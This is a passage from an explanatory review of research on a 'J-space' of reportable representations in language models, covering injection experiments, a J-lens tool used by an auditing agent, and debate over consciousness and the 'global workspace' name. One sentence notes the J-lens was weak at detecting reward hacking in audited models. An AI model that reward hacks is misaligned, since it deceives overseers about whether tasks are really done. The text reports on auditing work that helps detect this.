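These results support the claim that models report mainly from the J-space and extend it to another family of models. They also show that an activation can contain a concept that neither the J-space nor the model's report reveals. But reportability increased smoothly as Viswanath enlarged the J-space component, which suggests that the J-space has no sharp boundary. The injections were also artificial, so the results may not apply to information that the model computes itself.

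Nanda does not trust natural-language autoencoders enough to treat their descriptions as true. Viswanath's experiment partly avoids this problem because the experimenter knew which concept was present. Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an AI agent that audits other models. According to Nanda's review, the J-lens was moderately better than SAEs and in some settings about as good as natural-language autoencoders, but much worse at detecting language switching and reward hacking.

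### The representations and the name

The name "global workspace" also suggests consciousness, because the theory is about how people become conscious of information. Butlin and colleagues distinguish access consciousness (information is available for reasoning and report) from phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). Gurnee and colleagues study access and take no position on experience. Anthropic also says the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. Butlin and colleagues think the findings should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once researchers fully explain access.

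Nanda accepts the scientific claim that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and that the J-lens helps researchers find it. He gives no strong opinion on the philosophical claim that this resembles a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting of the study's claims. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations and some signs that these form a unified stream. They think the claim of a workspace-like structure needs more evidence, but they don't object to the name.

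Many interventions in Claude show that verbalizable representations contribute to reasoning, and tests on open models partly support this. "Global workspace" is a reasonable name for a hypothesis about what these representations do, especially since it has suggested new experiments. But it is premature as a description of how the model is built, because nobody has yet shown that specialised processors compete to enter the J-space or that all of them receive its contents.
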